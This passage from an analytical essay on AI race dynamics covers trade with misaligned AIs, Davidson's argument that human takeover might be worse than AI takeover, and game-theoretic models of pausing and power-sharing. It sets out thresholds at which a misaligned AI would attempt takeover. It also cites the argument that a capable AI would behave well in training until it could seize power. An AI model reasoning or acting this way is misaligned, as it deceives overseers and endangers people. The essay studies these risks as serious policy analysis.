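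How long the peace would last depends on the AI's strength and values. Suppose trade gives it a tenth of what it would have if it controlled everything, and a failed takeover would leave it with almost nothing. An AI with linear values should attack once its chance of success passes 10 percent. With logarithmic values and 10,000 units at stake, it should wait until the chance passes 75 percent. MacAskill proposes a safety approach he calls "modesty", building AIs that would gain little from taking over the world. Trade would work best with AIs like that, and worst with a superintelligence that was almost certain to win.

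People also need something to sell. Salib and Goldstein expect them to have it for longer than many commentators think, partly because people may stay better than AIs at some valuable tasks. The computer scientist David Duvenaud gave a reason for doubt in an interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, although he wasn't responding to Salib and Goldstein. The English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. People could likewise keep all their property rights and still end up with a tiny share of an economy run by AIs.

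MacAskill sees advantages and dangers in economic rights for AIs. An AI that could earn money would have less reason to seize power, and companies that had to pay their AIs would develop new ones more slowly. But granting too many rights too early could make it easier for people to lose control, and a country that did so alone would fall behind its rivals.

Trade of this kind raises M by making some misaligned AIs safe to live with. It helps much less once an AI has taken control and no longer needs anything from people. In *AI 2027*, for example, the misaligned AI bargains with another AI rather than with people.

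### Takeover by people and takeover by AI

M might also exceed L because some people would make worse rulers than a misaligned AI. Tom Davidson argues for this possibility in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025). Evolution often favoured selfishness and cruelty in people, while developers try to reward AIs only for good behaviour and can monitor them far more closely. Davidson also finds current models kinder and more honest than most people.

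However, an AI that seizes power is not a typical AI, since its training must have failed in some way. Davidson thinks the training may have failed mainly to make it accept human control, so it could still have fairly good values. A person who seizes the world is more likely than most people to be narcissistic, vengeful or sadistic. An AI would probably have no desire for revenge and would be better at avoiding disastrous mistakes with threats and commitments.

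Davidson acknowledges that future AIs may learn mostly from automated tasks that reward success rather than kindness, and might then use the cosmos for things people find worthless. He still leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

Many readers disagreed with Davidson in the LessWrong discussion of his *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. Some thought he would be right only if alignment is easy. They argued that a capable AI would behave well in training until it could take over, whatever its goals, so its good behaviour reveals little about them. Others argued that an AI is much more likely than a dictator to cause human extinction, after which nothing could improve, whereas a dictatorship might eventually change. A defender of Davidson's view answered that a ruler with absolute power might replace most people with AIs he found better company.

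The readers also disagreed about what a dictator would do with distant galaxies. One suggested that he would make life miserable nearby but care little about places he would never see, so most of the universe might turn out fairly well. Another expected him to send probes everywhere and turn all matter into reserves to prolong his own life. For a person with linear values, L would be fairly high even under a tyrant on the first view, but almost zero on the second.

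Davidson's conclusion is awkward for the argument from bargaining, because if L is 0.1 and M is 0.3, a party would accept 21 extra points of misalignment risk for the better odds of winning, up from 11. But his argument also applies to a takeover by someone on the party's own side, so it would lower W. It gives people a reason to prevent anyone from ruling alone, and a rival that kept a power-sharing deal would not rule alone.

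### How a deal could change the danger

A deal could change m for every party, not just for one that cuts corners. Roussel and colleagues model two countries that can each race, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if that country wins, or pause to make their AI completely safe. In one version, the countries are evenly matched and have equal odds of winning if both race or both pause. If only one races, it has an 82 percent chance of winning.

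If catastrophe and defeat are both worth 0, each country races whatever the other does. The model's equations imply that if a country values a rival's win at least 61 percent as much as its own, it would rather pause if the other also pauses. At about 90 percent, each would pause even if the other raced.

The side that is behind needs more persuading to pause. If the leader has a 73 percent chance of winning when both make the same choice, it will join a mutual pause when L is at least 0.28, while its rival will join only when L is at least about 0.74. Roussel and colleagues warn that a leader's pause can tempt the other country to speed up and overtake it. A believable promise from the leader to share would reduce that temptation.

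MacAskill suggests that China might even let the United States develop superintelligence alone in return for verified guarantees of shared power and benefits. The United States could then slow down at dangerous moments without fear of being overtaken. He would want power spread widely within the leading country or coalition to keep it from becoming an autocracy.

Promising to share the prize might not by itself slow anyone down. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a country's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures rivalry. A country that gives up one unit of capability alone loses one unit of security, whatever ψ is. If both give up a unit, each loses only 1 − ψ. Sharing the prize might lower ψ, but in this model a country that slowed down alone would still lose just as much security, so the two countries would also need to limit their speed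 together.

A higher L can even weaken an agreement to go slowly. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that states would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AIs. The less terrible it would be to lose the race that follows, the more tempting it is to break an agreement, especially when the risk of catastrophe is low.

Hostile talk could also undo some of the benefit. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticises Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which each country mistakes the other's defensive steps for aggression. If each government described a deal as a way to contain the other, both might keep racing in secret.

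Power-sharing could also prolong the rivalry. Two surviving powers might keep building stronger AIs for decades, each afraid to stop. If a deal cut m from 20 to 10 percent at first, an added risk of 0.4 percent a year from the continuing rivalry would cancel the improvement over 30 years. Even well-aligned AIs might not prevent this, because rivals that put power first could gain influence over those that don't, as Rendall and colleagues point out. Duvenaud similarly fears that AIs loyal to particular groups could together lead civilisation to an outcome nobody wants.

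Rendall and colleagues think joint research on AI safety could succeed even if more ambitious agreements fail, because it would help whichever country reaches AGI first to align it. Suppose such research lowered m, the chance of misaligned AI, from 20 to 15 percent, and left p, a party's chance of winning, at 50 percent. If L, the value to that party of a rival's victory relative to its own, were 0.1, the party would gain about as much as it would from raising p by 4 percentage points. If L were 0.9, it would gain more than it would from raising p to 100 percent.
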